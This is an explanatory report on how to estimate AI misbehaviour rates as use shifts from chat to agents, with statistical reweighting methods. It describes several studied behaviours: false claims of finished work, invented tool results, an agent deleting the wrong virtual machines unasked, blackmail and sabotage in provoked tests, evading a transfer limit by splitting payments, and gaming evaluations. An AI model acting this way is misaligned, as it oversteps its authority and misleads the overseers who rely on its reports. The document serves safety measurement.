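To test whether people catch dangerous commands at permission prompts, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for what they knew only as a coding study. In each session, it replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Testers refused 13.6% of these commands, while auto mode blocked 89% of them. Of the 116 commands that auto mode let through, testers caught only six. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that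 appeared after 50 or more prompts.

The testers weren't working on their own code, so they had less reason to be careful, and Anthropic published the result to support its own product change. People did better in another experiment, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), where they approved between 40% and 67% of the overreaching actions they saw in prompts, depending on how the system handled permissions. Since they refused at least a third, 13.6% shouldn't serve as a general estimate of how well people screen actions.

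Some permission prompts are also hard to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of problems with agents and files. Of these, 80 involved auto-approval and 31 involved prompts that didn't give the user enough information. For example, a request to run a script called setup.py looks routine but doesn't show what the script will do. Since every report describes a problem, these counts can't show how often auto-approval leads to one.

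Auto mode probably reduces risk for someone who approves everything, because the classifier will block some actions that the user would have let through. Someone who reads every command carefully could lose some protection. The change in default affects both kinds of user, so its overall effect depends on how many there are of each.

### Permission is harder to measure than autonomy

The names of these settings can be misleading. Skipping a "permission prompt" in Claude Code gives the agent more autonomy by letting it act without approval, but doesn't change which files or accounts it could reach with approval. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* argues that developers can choose an agent's level of autonomy even when its capabilities and environment stay fixed.

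Autonomy is better measured than permission, because session logs record how long an agent worked, when a person approved an action and when someone interrupted. Researchers usually have to infer permission. For the API part of its February study, Anthropic had Claude judge each tool call from its context, including the customer's instructions and the conversation so far. About 80% of calls appeared to come from agents with at least one safeguard, 73% to have a human involved in some way, and 0.8% to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

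None of these figures measures permission directly. The first combines restricted permissions with requirements for human approval, which limit autonomy. The last covers what agents did, which is weak evidence of what they could have done. For example, the 0.8% doesn't reflect an agent's ability to delete a customer database if the agent has never done so.

The 73% figure for human involvement is also probably too high. In manual checks, Claude was nearly always right when it found no human involved, but it sometimes reported one when there wasn't, such as when the agent was processing a message a person had written. However, some customers may have had people check the results later, which Anthropic couldn't see. Human involvement was lower on complex tasks, at 67% of calls compared with 87% on the simplest. Approving every step becomes impractical when there are many, and complex tasks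 may come disproportionately from experienced users. Applying the 73% average to all tasks would understate how often agents do complex work without a human.

Claude also scored the calls from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy. Calls that carried out cryptocurrency trades averaged 7.7 for autonomy and 2.2 for risk, while those that retrieved patients' medical records averaged 3.2 for autonomy and 4.4 for risk. So an agent under fairly close direction can still handle sensitive material. The scores are rough, and Anthropic couldn't tell whether the trades were real. It believes many of the riskiest-looking calls came from security tests.

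Users' settings provide firmer data. In June 2026, according to Anthropic, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands (text instructions to the operating system) run without asking. About 5% of users allowed every command. Another 43% allowed any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly as permissive because a Python program can do almost anything a shell command can. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips all permission prompts. But these settings mostly describe approval and don't show whether the computer contains a practice project or a company's customer records.

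In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 53% of developers said they restrict their agents' access, but only 20% said they log or audit what the agents do. Permissions can also expand when a product gains a feature. The Decoder reports that Anthropic now lets Cowork operate Mac and Windows desktops directly. A feature like that could give an agent access to new programs even if turn lengths and approval habits stayed the same.

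## Does the same model misbehave more often in agentic work than in chat?

Moving use from chat to agents changes a model's overall misbehaviour rate only if the rate differs between the two. Testing this requires counting how often the same model shows the same behaviour in ordinary chat and in ordinary agentic use, with the same unit for both. Developers have published hardly any such figures, but the few available suggest that the answer depends on the behaviour. Some failures need tools or a long task, others occur mostly in conversation, and a new model can improve in chat while getting worse as an agent.

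### Rates in ordinary use

GPT-5.4 provides the closest thing to a comparison on ordinary traffic. Williams and colleagues measured its behaviour in ChatGPT, and OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) gives a rate for coding agents inside OpenAI. The company estimated the coding rate by replaying employees' earlier sessions with simulated tools, and it covers only misbehaviour of "severity 3". OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), which uses a slightly different scale, defines this level as behaviour that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting data from cloud storage without approval.

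| What GPT-5.4 did | Context | Rate per 100,000 turns |
|---|---|---|
| Presented information as true although its own reasoning indicated otherwise | ChatGPT | 322 |
| Claimed to have completed a task or answered a question when it had not | ChatGPT | 259 |
| Presented uncertain or incomplete information as certain or complete | ChatGPT | 247 |
| Misstated or invented the results of tools | ChatGPT | 207 |
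| Produced disallowed sexual content | ChatGPT | 110 |
| Encouraged harmful emotional dependence | ChatGPT | 32 |
| Any severity 3 behaviour | OpenAI's internal coding | about 10 |

The bottom row doesn't show that GPT-5.4 is safer as a coding agent. According to OpenAI, most misbehaviour in coding is low severity, such as overstating how well a job went, so the severity 3 rate excludes most of it. A false report that a task is finished counts in the ChatGPT figures but usually wouldn't count in the coding figure. The coding figure also covers only OpenAI's staff, whom the ChatGPT figures exclude.

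Which context carries more risk also depends on severity. Per turn, GPT-5.4 falsely claimed to have finished its work in ChatGPT roughly 26 times as often as it took a severity 3 action in coding. A coding turn is still more dangerous if the average severity 3 action does more than 26 times as much harm as the average false claim.

In the ChatGPT data, calculator hacking means using the web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as if the model had run a search. It allows a clean comparison because it can't happen without a tool. GPT-5.4 did this in about 35 of every 100,000 replies. If a fifth of all its replies used a tool, roughly ChatGPT's share in June, the rate was about 0.18% with tools and zero without them. The ChatGPT figures therefore mix different contexts, and OpenAI could learn a good deal by reporting replies with and without tools separately.

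Indirect evidence also suggests that context matters more for some behaviours than for others. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, replayed conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, to predict how often OpenAI's models misbehave in ChatGPT. They identified six behaviours as most relevant to agentic tasks, including the four most common ones in the table. Their prediction errors for these six were about 37 times as large as for the rest. Larger errors would be expected if the six rates depend heavily on context, because WildChat consists mostly of short chats with little agentic work. The figure doesn't mean that models misbehave 37 times as often when they work as agents, since a prediction can be too high or too low.

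### Chat and agentic rates can move in opposite directions

Before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026, OpenAI compared it with GPT-5.5 in chat and agentic work. Based on replayed ChatGPT conversations, it expected about 30% fewer false claims of completed work and 10% less concealed uncertainty, but 40% more disallowed sexual content. In replayed internal coding sessions, the new model took severity 3 actions more often than GPT-5.5, and OpenAI saw increases of similar size when it monitored employees' real use. In one case, a user had authorised the model to delete three virtual machines (simulated computers). The model couldn't find them, so it ran the clean-up on three others without asking and may have destroyed unsaved work. OpenAI describes the absolute rate of such behaviour as low.

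Suppose, in the invented example from earlier, that a new model cuts the chat rate from 0.1% to 0.07% but raises the unattended agent's rate from 2% to 3%. The overall rate falls from 0.155% to 0.138% under the old, chat-heavy mix, but rises from 0.525% to 0.66% under the new mix. A developer who checked the new model only against the old mix would report an improvement and miss the increase under the new one.

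Agentic work may not fully explain GPT-5.6 Sol's increase. OpenAI suspects that part of it comes from the model's persistence at the highest reasoning settings, which OpenAI staff use widely. OpenAI also saw stronger effects when the instructions emphasised persistence. A customer who runs the model at a lower setting on short jobs might see a much smaller change.

The agentic rate fell again with the next model. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks, GPT-6 Astra received roughly half as many flags for higher-severity misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). An agentic rate from July could therefore have been about double the rate for the model that OpenAI released in September. Transformer, a news site about AI, reported that Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, also found low rates for Astra in its own tests.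 Apollo said these were not substantial evidence either way, because the model so often recognised the tests. This objection probably applies less to replays of real work, which look less like tests.

Some misbehaviour should become rarer as use moves to agents. Disallowed sexual content and emotional dependence arise from personal conversation and are unlikely to come up often while an agent fixes a payroll program. If GPT-5.4's 0.11% rate for sexual content applied to all chat and the agentic rate were zero, a fall in chat's share of use from 90% to 50% would cut the overall rate from 0.099% to 0.055%. The zero is a guess, probably close for coding but less accurate for an agent that answers its owner's private messages.

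### Tests that set out to provoke misbehaviour

Much higher rates for agents come from tests designed to make the model misbehave. *Stress testing deliberative alignment for anti-scheming training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) tested for covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule. Anthropic's agentic misalignment tests place a model in a fictional ethical dilemma, often with a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time, averaged over tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

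A risk estimate can't use a figure like the 22% as p(c) for agentic work, because it is the chance of misbehaviour when testers have supplied both a motive and an opportunity. How much it adds to the overall rate depends on how often people's real tasks resemble that situation. If one task in ten million did, the model would misbehave in this way about twice in every 100 million tasks. Nobody knows the true frequency, and models often recognise such tests, which may change what they do.

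Developers publish test results for agents and traffic figures for chat, which are hard to compare because they cover different situations. Claude Sonnet 4's 22% is about 85 times GPT-5.4's rate of false completion claims in ChatGPT, but most of that gap could come from the choice of situations. Difficult prompts inflate rates in chat too, as the Challenging Prompts results showed. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes safety tests for agents that also draw on difficult cases, so their error rates don't estimate ordinary use either. Test and traffic evidence can diverge widely, as they did for GPT-5.6 Sol. The evaluation group METR didn't consider its measurements of the model's capabilities robust, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, while OpenAI found serious misbehaviour to be rare in its own coding traffic.

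A provoked test is more useful for comparing contexts if it presents the same situations with and without tools. Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) did this in *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* with two open-weight models, Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral 7B. The models handled requests for bank transfers. The rules limited each transaction to $1,000 and banned splitting larger payments to get around the limit. Each prompt ran once without tools, once with a transfer tool that blocked forbidden transfers, and once with a version of the tool that let them through.

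Without tools, Llama never gave an answer that broke the rules, but with tools it made or attempted forbidden transfers in 63% of plain requests. The rate was 85% when the prompt described the transfer as an internal adjustment and 12% when it cited an emergency. In one example, a model refused in text to move $2,000 because of the limit, but when it had the tool, it sent $1,000 twice.

The experiment used the same prompts with and without tools but measured somewhat different outcomes. Without tools, the researchers could count only bad advice, since a forbidden transfer was impossible. With tools, they counted transfers and attempts. The paper's abstract describes both models as fully compliant in text, but Mistral's text responses broke the rules in up to 18% of scenarios, depending on the type of prompt. For emergency appeals, its rate was 18% with or without tools, and on plain requests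 it made no forbidden transfers. Both models are also well behind those people use in late 2026. The experiment is decent evidence that access to tools can change whether a model keeps to a rule, but poor evidence of how large the effect is in current products.

### Does alignment training on chat carry over to agents?

Training could cause a gap between the two contexts, and Anthropic believes it did in Claude 4. The vast majority of the data used to teach those models to be helpful, honest and harmless was chat without agentic tool use. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that this kind of data was enough when people used models mainly for conversation, but not for agentic settings like the blackmail test.

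Their later experiments show that the benefits of training on chat data can carry over to agentic work if the data is good enough. They first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which an assistant passed up an unethical opportunity much like those in the tests. This only reduced its misbehaviour rate from 22% to 15%. Transcripts in which the assistant also reasoned about its values reduced the rate to about 3%, and a larger set of them reduced it to about 1%. The researchers then got the same result with a set 28 times smaller, made up entirely of chats in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives careful advice.

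What the chats taught seems to have mattered more than whether they involved tools. In the final step of producing them, Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's written statement of how it wants Claude to behave. Without that step, the misbehaviour rate was 19%. Anthropic also reports that, in another experiment, after a model had learned from its specification (a document that sets out its intended behaviour), further training on simple one-turn conversations could improve its conduct as a company's email agent.

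Adding tool descriptions to chat training still helped a little, even though none of the exercises required using the tools. When Kutasov and colleagues added them to some exercises, along with more varied background instructions, the model improved faster on the agentic tests.

Teaching a model to use tools can also make it less safe. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) reports that versions of Llama 3.3 70B trained on synthetic tool-use conversations leaked information more often than the original model in an agentic test, even when the conversations were harmless. A version trained on ToolACE, another tool-use dataset, leaked in 7.3% of runs, which was more than the original model but much less than the other versions. The damage was narrow, since none of the models schemed in a separate set of tests.

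These training results all come from artificial tests, where a good score can be misleading. Training on scenarios like the tests brought Claude Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate close to zero, but in situations far from that training it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5. Opus 4.5 scored 0% on the agentic misalignment tests, but Kutasov and colleagues caution that it could still take harmful actions in situations they haven't tested. A developer therefore has to measure how often a model misbehaves in agentic work separately, even if it behaves well in chat.

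### Longer runs give more chances to fail

Because agents take many steps, a small failure rate per action becomes a much larger one per run, as in the earlier example of 300 actions. In general, if each action goes wrong independently with probability h, the chance of at least one failure in a run of n actions is

$$P = 1-(1-h)^n$$

If h is 0.01%, P is about 2% for 200 actions, 9.5% for 1,000 and 63% for 10,000. To match GPT-5.4's rate of 0.26% per ChatGPT reply, an agent that takes 200 actions could go wrong on only about 0.0013% of them. But a conversation with five replies, each with a 0.26% chance of failure, has about a 1.3% chance of at least one failure, so comparing a whole agent run with a single reply makes chat look better than it is.

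Real failures are unlikely to be independent. One misunderstanding can produce several bad actions, as it did when GPT-5.6 Sol cleaned up three wrong machines. Write m for the average number of failures in those runs that have any. The chance that a run has at least one is then

$$P = \frac{nh}{m}$$

where nh is the average number of failures across all runs. With 200 actions and h at 0.01%, nh is 0.02. If failures come in groups of ten, only 0.2% of runs go wrong instead of 2%, but each of those runs contains ten failures. The total number of bad actions is the same. Clustering is good news for someone who counts spoiled jobs, and makes no difference to someone who counts deleted files.

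Failures can also concentrate in certain runs, for instance those with unclear instructions. Suppose 1% of runs have a failure rate of 1% per action and the others never fail. The average is still 0.01% per action, but only 0.87% of 200-action runs include a failure, and that share can never exceed 1%, however long the runs are. Someone who assumed that failures were independent would expect 63% of 10,000-action runs to include one.

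The independence formula can also underestimate risk if later actions are riskier than earlier ones. Suppose the failure rate per action is 0.01% for the first 100 actions and 0.05% for the next 100. About 5.8% of 200-action runs would then go wrong, but a tester who extrapolated from the first 100 actions would expect about 2%. OpenAI advises people to supervise GPT-5.6's coding work, particularly over long runs. That advice makes sense even if the rate per action stays constant, so it isn't evidence that the rate rises.

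To distinguish these cases, a developer needs to know how many failures occur in each run and when they occur. OpenAI has a system that could supply this information for its own coding agents. Tarre (2026), in *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct*, reported that the system reviews the agents' sessions after they end and examines both the tool use and the model's reasoning.

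## How can tested rates be reweighted to a new mix?

A developer who has kept test results separate by context can apply importance weights to reuse them after the mix changes. This gives the right answer on average if the rate within each context stays the same and the tests include every context in which people use the model. The estimate can still be imprecise, because a context that is now common may have had very few trials.

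### Weighting the test results

Write t(c) for a context's share of the test trials (earlier, the same letter stood for its share of tokens). As before, q(c) is its share of deployment and p(c) its misbehaviour rate. Multiplying and dividing by t(c) leaves the overall rate R unchanged, so

$$R=\sum_c q(c)\,p(c)=\sum_c t(c)\,\frac{q(c)}{t(c)}\,p(c)=\sum_c t(c)\,w(c)\,p(c)$$

where w(c) = q(c)/t(c) is the importance weight. The first sum is an average over deployment. The last is an average over the tests, with each context's rate multiplied by its weight. If a context makes up 2% of the tests and 10% of use, its weight is 5, and each of its trials counts five times.

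To estimate R from n trials, let yᵢ be 1 if the model misbehaved in trial i and 0 if it didn't, and let cᵢ be the context of that trial. The estimate is

$$\hat R=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w(c_i)\,y_i$$

The standard reference for this kind of weighting is Shimodaira (2000), *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*. Shimodaira fits statistical models by weighting each data point's contribution to the log-likelihood, a measure of how well the model fits. An evaluator uses the same ratio to weight the test results of a finished model.

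Pollsters do something equivalent, called post-stratification. If 20% of the people they interview are under 30 but 30% of the population is, they work out the average answer in each age group and combine the averages using the population's shares. Suppose context c has n_c trials and k_c failures, so that t(c) is n_c/n. Then

$$\hat R=\sum_c \frac{q(c)}{n_c/n}\cdot\frac{k_c}{n}=\sum_c q(c)\,\frac{k_c}{n_c}$$

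The total n cancels, which leaves each context's observed failure rate multiplied by its share of use. With discrete contexts, importance weighting and post-stratification are therefore the same calculation.

*Persona-Augmented Benchmarking* (2025) used post-stratification on a language model test. The researchers rewrote test questions in different writing styles. Some rewrites failed, which could leave too many easy questions in the new set. To correct for this, they grouped the questions by difficulty and weighted each group by its share of the original test.

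### A worked example

Suppose a developer tested the invented model from earlier on 10,000 tasks, split among the three contexts in the same proportions as the old mix. Use has since moved to the new mix.

| Deployment context (invented) | Trials | Failures | Test share t(c) | New share q(c) | Weight w(c) | Weighted failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 9,000 | 9 | 90% | 50% | 0.56 | 5.0 |
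| Supervised agent | 900 | 5 | 9% | 35% | 3.9 | 19.4 |
| Unattended agent | 100 | 2 | 1% | 15% | 15 | 30.0 |
| All | 10,000 | 16 | 100% | 100% | | **54.4** |

The unweighted failure rate is 16 in 10,000, or 0.16%, which is a good estimate for the old mix. The weighted rate is 0.54%, close to the true 0.525% under the new mix. It is slightly too high because the supervised agent happened to fail 5 times in 900 trials, a little more often than its true rate of 0.5%.

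More than half of the weighted total comes from the unattended agent's two failures in 100 trials. One more would have raised the estimate from 0.54% to 0.69%, while one more failure in chat would have raised it only to 0.55%. The 95% confidence interval for the unattended agent's rate runs from about 0.24% to 7%, so even if the other two rates were exactly right, the overall rate could be anywhere from about 0.28% to 1.3%.

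The standard error, or how far the estimate typically falls from the truth by chance, is about 0.04 percentage points for the old mix and 0.23 for the new one. The unattended agent accounts for about 85% of the variance (the square of the standard error) under the new mix. Running 900 more unattended trials would cut the new mix's standard error to about 0.11 points, but another 9,000 chat trials would make almost no difference.

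A developer who knows the new mix before testing can do better still. A rule called Neyman allocation, after the statistician Jerzy Neyman, makes the number of trials in each context proportional to

$$q(c)\sqrt{p(c)\,[1-p(c)]}$$

This gives more trials to contexts that are common in use and whose outcomes vary most. In the example, it assigns about 26% of trials to chat, 40% to supervised agents and 34% to unattended agents, and the standard error falls to 0.06 points with the same 10,000 trials. The developer has to guess the failure rates first, but a rough guess from a small pilot would still be much better than testing unattended agents 100 times.

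### Why large weights reduce precision

A trial with a weight of 15 contributes 15 times as much to the total as a trial with a weight of 1, and the variance of its contribution is 225 times as large. A common summary of this effect is the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted trials that would give about the same precision:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

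In the example, the weights add up to 10,000 and their squares to about 38,900, so the effective sample size is about 2,570. If use shifted further, to 30% chat, 40% supervised agents and 30% unattended agents, the effective sample size would fall to about 920. The developer would then get a less precise estimate of the rate in actual use from the same tests.

The formula comes from the survey statistician Leslie Kish. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025), which develops methods for evaluating language models, gives an equivalent version. When the weights average 1, the effective sample size is n / (1 + variance of the weights). The variance in the example is 2.89, so the effective sample size is about a quarter of n.

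*When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026) treats an effective sample size above 10% of the original as adequate, and one between 1% and 10% as usable with caution. The example's effective sample size is 2,570, or 26% of the original, which is well above the 10% threshold even though the estimate depends on two failures. The threshold was a poor guide here because the formula uses only the weights, not where the failures occur. An effective sample size of 2,570 would be about right if failures were equally common in every context. Since they are concentrated in the context with the largest weight, the estimate is only as precise as one from about 1,040 trials drawn at random from the new mix.

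The formula can also understate how precise an estimate is. Under Neyman allocation, it gives an effective sample size of about 7,500, but the estimate is as precise as one from 13,800 random trials. A developer should therefore report the number of trials and failures in each context along with the effective sample size.

Cortes, Mansour and Mohri (2010), in *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting*, proved a limit on how far the true rate can exceed the weighted estimate. They were mainly interested in training, but their result for a single fixed model also applies to testing. If M is the largest weight and d₂ is the average squared weight, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

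$$R\le \hat R+\frac{2M\ln(1/\delta)}{3n}+\sqrt{\frac{2d_2\ln(1/\delta)}{n}}$$

The last term usually matters most, and n/d₂ is the effective sample size when the weights average 1. In the example, M is 15 and d₂ is 3.89, so at 95% confidence the bound adds about 5.1 percentage points to the estimate of 0.54%, compared with about 2.5 if the weights were equal. A true rate of 5.7% would fall within the bound, which is very loose for such a rare behaviour. The bound is more useful for showing that a large average squared weight makes weighting unreliable.

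Cortes and colleagues also describe a case where the tests seem to cover deployment but the weighting still fails. Test cases follow a bell curve, and deployment cases follow one with the same centre but ten times the spread. A few extreme test cases receive so much weight that they dominate the rest. In another experiment, they trained a classifier on weighted data. Its error rate stayed near 50% even with 5,000 examples when the training data had 0.3 times the spread of the target data, but it learned successfully at 0.75 times the spread.

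If an evaluator calculates a weight for every step of an agent's run, the weight of the whole run is the product of those weights and can become extreme. Fifty steps with a weight of 1.2 each give a run a weight of about 9,100. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (2026), a study of computer-recommended stroke treatment, multiplied weights across successive decisions. In one analysis, 44,894 patients had an effective sample size of 93.6, and the largest weight was almost a quadrillion. For agents, it is usually safer to assign each whole run to one context and give it a single weight.

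### Normalised and clipped weights

The weights average exactly 1 in the example because the test shares are exactly 90%, 9% and 1%. If the developer had drawn the trials at random, the shares would vary. If the draw produced 120 unattended trials and 8,980 chats but the developer kept the planned weights, the weights would add up to about 10,289, and a model that failed every trial would have an estimated failure rate of 102.9%.

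Self-normalised weights prevent this by dividing the weighted failures by the sum of the weights instead of by n:

$$\hat R_{\text{norm}}=\frac{\sum_i w_i\,y_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Normalising the weights keeps the estimated rate from exceeding 100%, and the evaluator needs to know only their relative sizes. It also introduces a small bias. Cortes and colleagues showed that the normalised and ordinary weights are very likely to be close when the average squared weight is limited and the sample is large. Normalising doesn't fully correct for a sample that happens to contain too many or too few trials of one kind. With 120 unattended trials, unattended agents would have 17.5% of the total weight when their true share of use is 15%. Recalculating the weights from the actual number of trials of each kind, as post-stratification does, restores the 15%.

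Clipping replaces every weight above some limit with the limit. If the developer in the example clips at 5, the unattended agent's weight falls from 15 to 5, which is the same as counting unattended agents as 5% of use instead of 15%. The standard error falls from 0.23 to about 0.11 percentage points, and the effective sample size rises to about 4,290. But the estimate averages 0.325%, well below the true 0.525%.

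With chance error and bias combined, the clipped and unclipped estimates are each typically off by about 0.23 points, but the clipped one is much more likely to be too low. With ten times as many trials, the typical error would fall to 0.07 points without clipping but only to 0.20 with it, because more data doesn't remove the bias.

Clipping is therefore risky when estimating misbehaviour. The largest weights belong to contexts whose share of use has grown well beyond their share of the tests. If these are mostly autonomous agents with high failure rates, clipping hides the increase in risk. Cortes and colleagues expect clipping to help less when large weights are real than when they come from errors in estimating the weights. In their classification experiment, clipping had no effect until they clipped the largest 1% of weights, and then it made performance worse. A developer who clips should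 at least also publish the unclipped estimate.

### Where the weights come from

The test shares are easy to calculate if testers record the context of each trial. To estimate the deployment shares, developers usually have a model classify a sample of usage logs, as Anthropic did with its customers' tool calls. Random sampling error is rarely a problem. With 10,000 logged tasks, a 15% share has a standard error of about 0.4 percentage points. An error of that size would change the example's overall rate by less than 0.01 percentage points.

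Systematic mistakes by the classifier matter more. If it wrongly moves a share ε of all use from context a to context b, the estimated overall rate changes by

$$\varepsilon\,[p(b)-p(a)]$$

Confusing two contexts barely changes the estimate when their failure rates are similar, but it matters more when the rates differ. For example, if the classifier labels a third of unattended runs as supervised, unattended agents appear to make up 10% of use instead of 15%, and the estimate falls from 0.525% to 0.45% even with the true failure rates. Anthropic's classifier tended to err in this direction, sometimes detecting human involvement where there was none. A developer can correct the shares by having people check a few hundred classified logs to estimate how often each kind of mistake occurs.

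Mistakes in labelling the tests can be worse, because mislabelling a small share of a large context's trials can distort the measured rate for a small context. If a classifier mislabels 50 of the 9,000 chat trials as unattended runs, the "unattended" group grows from 100 to 150 trials, still with about two failures. Its measured rate falls from 2% to about 1.4%, and its contribution to the overall rate falls from 0.30 to 0.21 percentage points. A classifier that labels more than 99% of chats correctly can therefore make the estimate for unattended agents almost a third too low. Testers can avoid this by recording the context when they create each trial.

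Contexts also multiply quickly when each has several features. Five kinds of task, four sets of tools, four levels of permission and three levels of supervision make 240 combinations, many of which would have few or no trials. Survey statisticians handle this with raking, which adjusts the weights until the tests match deployment on each feature separately. In *Aligning Validation with Deployment in Spatial Prediction*, Brenning and Suesse (2026) used raking to evaluate environmental maps, where monitoring stations are often unevenly spread. In simulations, weighting nearly eliminated or substantially reduced the bias of ordinary validation when the validation cases covered the conditions on the map.

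Raking can misestimate risk when a combination of features is especially dangerous. Suppose 15% of use is unattended and 20% involves payments. Anywhere from 0% to 15% of use could then have both features, and matching the two totals doesn't determine the actual share. If unattended payments are much riskier than either feature alone, the developer should treat them as a separate context and measure their share directly.

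An evaluator can also reweight trials without defining contexts. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* compares AI-generated consumer profiles with a company's real customers by training a classifier to distinguish them. Each profile's weight is proportional to (1 − e)/e, where e is the estimated probability that the profile is AI-generated. The same approach could work with test trials and logged tasks. A trial with an estimated 90% probability of being a logged task would get nine times the weight of one with a 50% probability. However, the weights would depend on whatever features the classifier picked up, including any unrelated to risk, such as the formatting of test prompts.

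Outcomes may also need weights if a company reviews only some of its agents' runs for misbehaviour, because the reviewed runs may be unusual. Ulichney and Coston (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, combine the importance weight with a second weight, equal to 1 divided by the probability that the outcome was observed. If reviewers checked a random tenth of unattended runs, the second weight would be 10 for each checked run. In tests on hospital records, a refined version of this method tracked the true error rate more accurately than methods that corrected only for the changed mix or only for unobserved outcomes. The method assumes that the recorded features explain which cases were reviewed, which the data alone can't confirm.

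### Weighted evaluation of language models and agents

*Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) found that the mix of questions in a test can change which model ranks highest. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) recommends weighting the parts of standard tests by their share of real use and publishing the weights. The weights in *Unified Deployment-Aware Evaluation of Open Reasoning Language Models* (2026) are only illustrative, such as 40% for a set of school mathematics problems and 10% for a test of truthfulness. A score based on illustrative weights describes a hypothetical user, so it can't replace an estimate based on usage logs.

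Nitarach, Ngampornsukswadi and colleagues (2026) show in *AMLworld-Compact* how much the weights can matter when the behaviour of interest is rare. They tested whether seven language models could spot money laundering in a synthetic set of just over a million transactions, of which 0.12% were illicit. To save money, they kept all 1,251 illicit transactions but only 2,502 of the legitimate ones. Each transaction's weight was 1 divided by its probability of selection. They kept all 363 legitimate transactions that simpler models scored as most suspicious, so these had a weight of 1. The other legitimate transactions in the sample each stood for about 470 on average.

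The researchers measured performance with the F1 score, which combines the share of flagged transactions that are illicit with the share of illicit transactions that the model flags. Without weights, the language models scored between 41% and 51%. With weights, they scored about 0.25%, roughly the same as a program that flags every transaction. A bank that saw only the unweighted score might think the models were moderately useful, even though almost all their alerts would be false.

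Keeping the most suspicious legitimate transactions also made estimates of the F1 score more precise. Nitarach and colleagues used one family of simpler models to choose the transactions and another to test the method. The typical error was at most 2.6 percentage points, compared with 4.4 to 7.4 points when they chose legitimate transactions at random. But their 95% confidence intervals were 27 to 55 points wide on average, so accurate estimates in these trials don't guarantee accuracy for a new model.

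Researchers use the same idea to find rare failures. In *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (2026), the Go2 robot failed so rarely that random testing would have taken about 2,800 runs to produce one failure. The researchers tested risky situations more often, then reweighted the results to correct for this. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) instead samples from an altered version of the model that fails more often, then weights each failure by how likely the original model is to write the same response. In an illustrative batch of 1,024 responses, the altered version produced 124 failures. This method can miss failures that the altered version rarely produces, so the researchers use it only to check another estimate.

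Evaluators can also weight models by how much people use them. *PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) tested how 24 models respond to requests that would shift power from one party to another, and weighted some results by each model's share of requests on OpenRouter. One model received 40% of the weight, so the effective sample size was only 5.3. Without that model, it would have been about 12. Weighting barely changed the estimate of bias for requests to take power from someone, but the weighted estimate would be sensitive to any change in the most popular model.

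Human grading is expensive. *Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals* (Zhang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to get more precise estimates from a small number of graded answers. An AI judge scores every test item, people grade a random subset, and the method uses the judge's scores to reduce random error without assuming that they are correct. The method was about 5.5 times as efficient as using the graded answers alone for estimating accuracy at different levels of difficulty or other features. Zhang and colleagues also derived a version that uses self-normalised weights to match a deployment mix, but they didn't test it.

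*CORA* (Feng, Du and colleagues, 2026) weights the calibration data for an agent that operates a phone. A separate model scores the risk of each action the agent proposes, and the agent carries out the action only if the score is below a threshold. The researchers choose the threshold to keep harmful actions that get through below a set limit, such as 5% of all proposed actions. Since people may use different apps from those in the calibration data, each app gets a weight equal to its share of recent use divided by its share of that data. Measuring recent use requires only a record of which apps people opened, with no labels for harm.

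Feng and colleagues clip these weights and add a safety margin equal to one extra harmful action with the maximum weight. With 1,075 calibration actions and an average weight of 1, a maximum weight of 15 would use up about 1.4 percentage points of the 5% limit before counting any observed harm, compared with less than 0.1 points for a maximum weight of 1. Large weights would therefore make the agent stop for help more often, which is sensible when there is little data about an app. Because of the clipping and other approximations, the researchers don't claim that the weighted version keeps the exact guarantee of the unweighted one.

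## Is the change really covariate shift?

Importance weights correct the shares q(c) but not the misbehaviour rates p(c), so they give the right answer only if each context's rate in deployment is still the same as it was in the tests.

If either condition fails, at least part of the change is concept shift. *A Primer on Domain Adaptation* (2020) warns that a reweighting factor can't simply correct for concept shift, because the factor would have to be the new p(c) divided by the old one, and anyone who knew the new p(c) wouldn't need to reweight.

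### Splitting a change into mix and rates

A developer who has shares and rates from two dates can work out how much of a change in the overall rate R came from each. The standard method is the Kitagawa decomposition, which the sociologist Evelyn Kitagawa introduced in 1955. It is the same formula that split the autonomy gap between Claude Code and chat. With subscript 0 for the earlier date and 1 for the later one,

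$$R_1-R_0=\sum_c \bar p(c)\,[q_1(c)-q_0(c)]+\sum_c \bar q(c)\,[p_1(c)-p_0(c)]$$

where a bar marks the average of the two dates. The first sum is the mix part and the second is the rate part.

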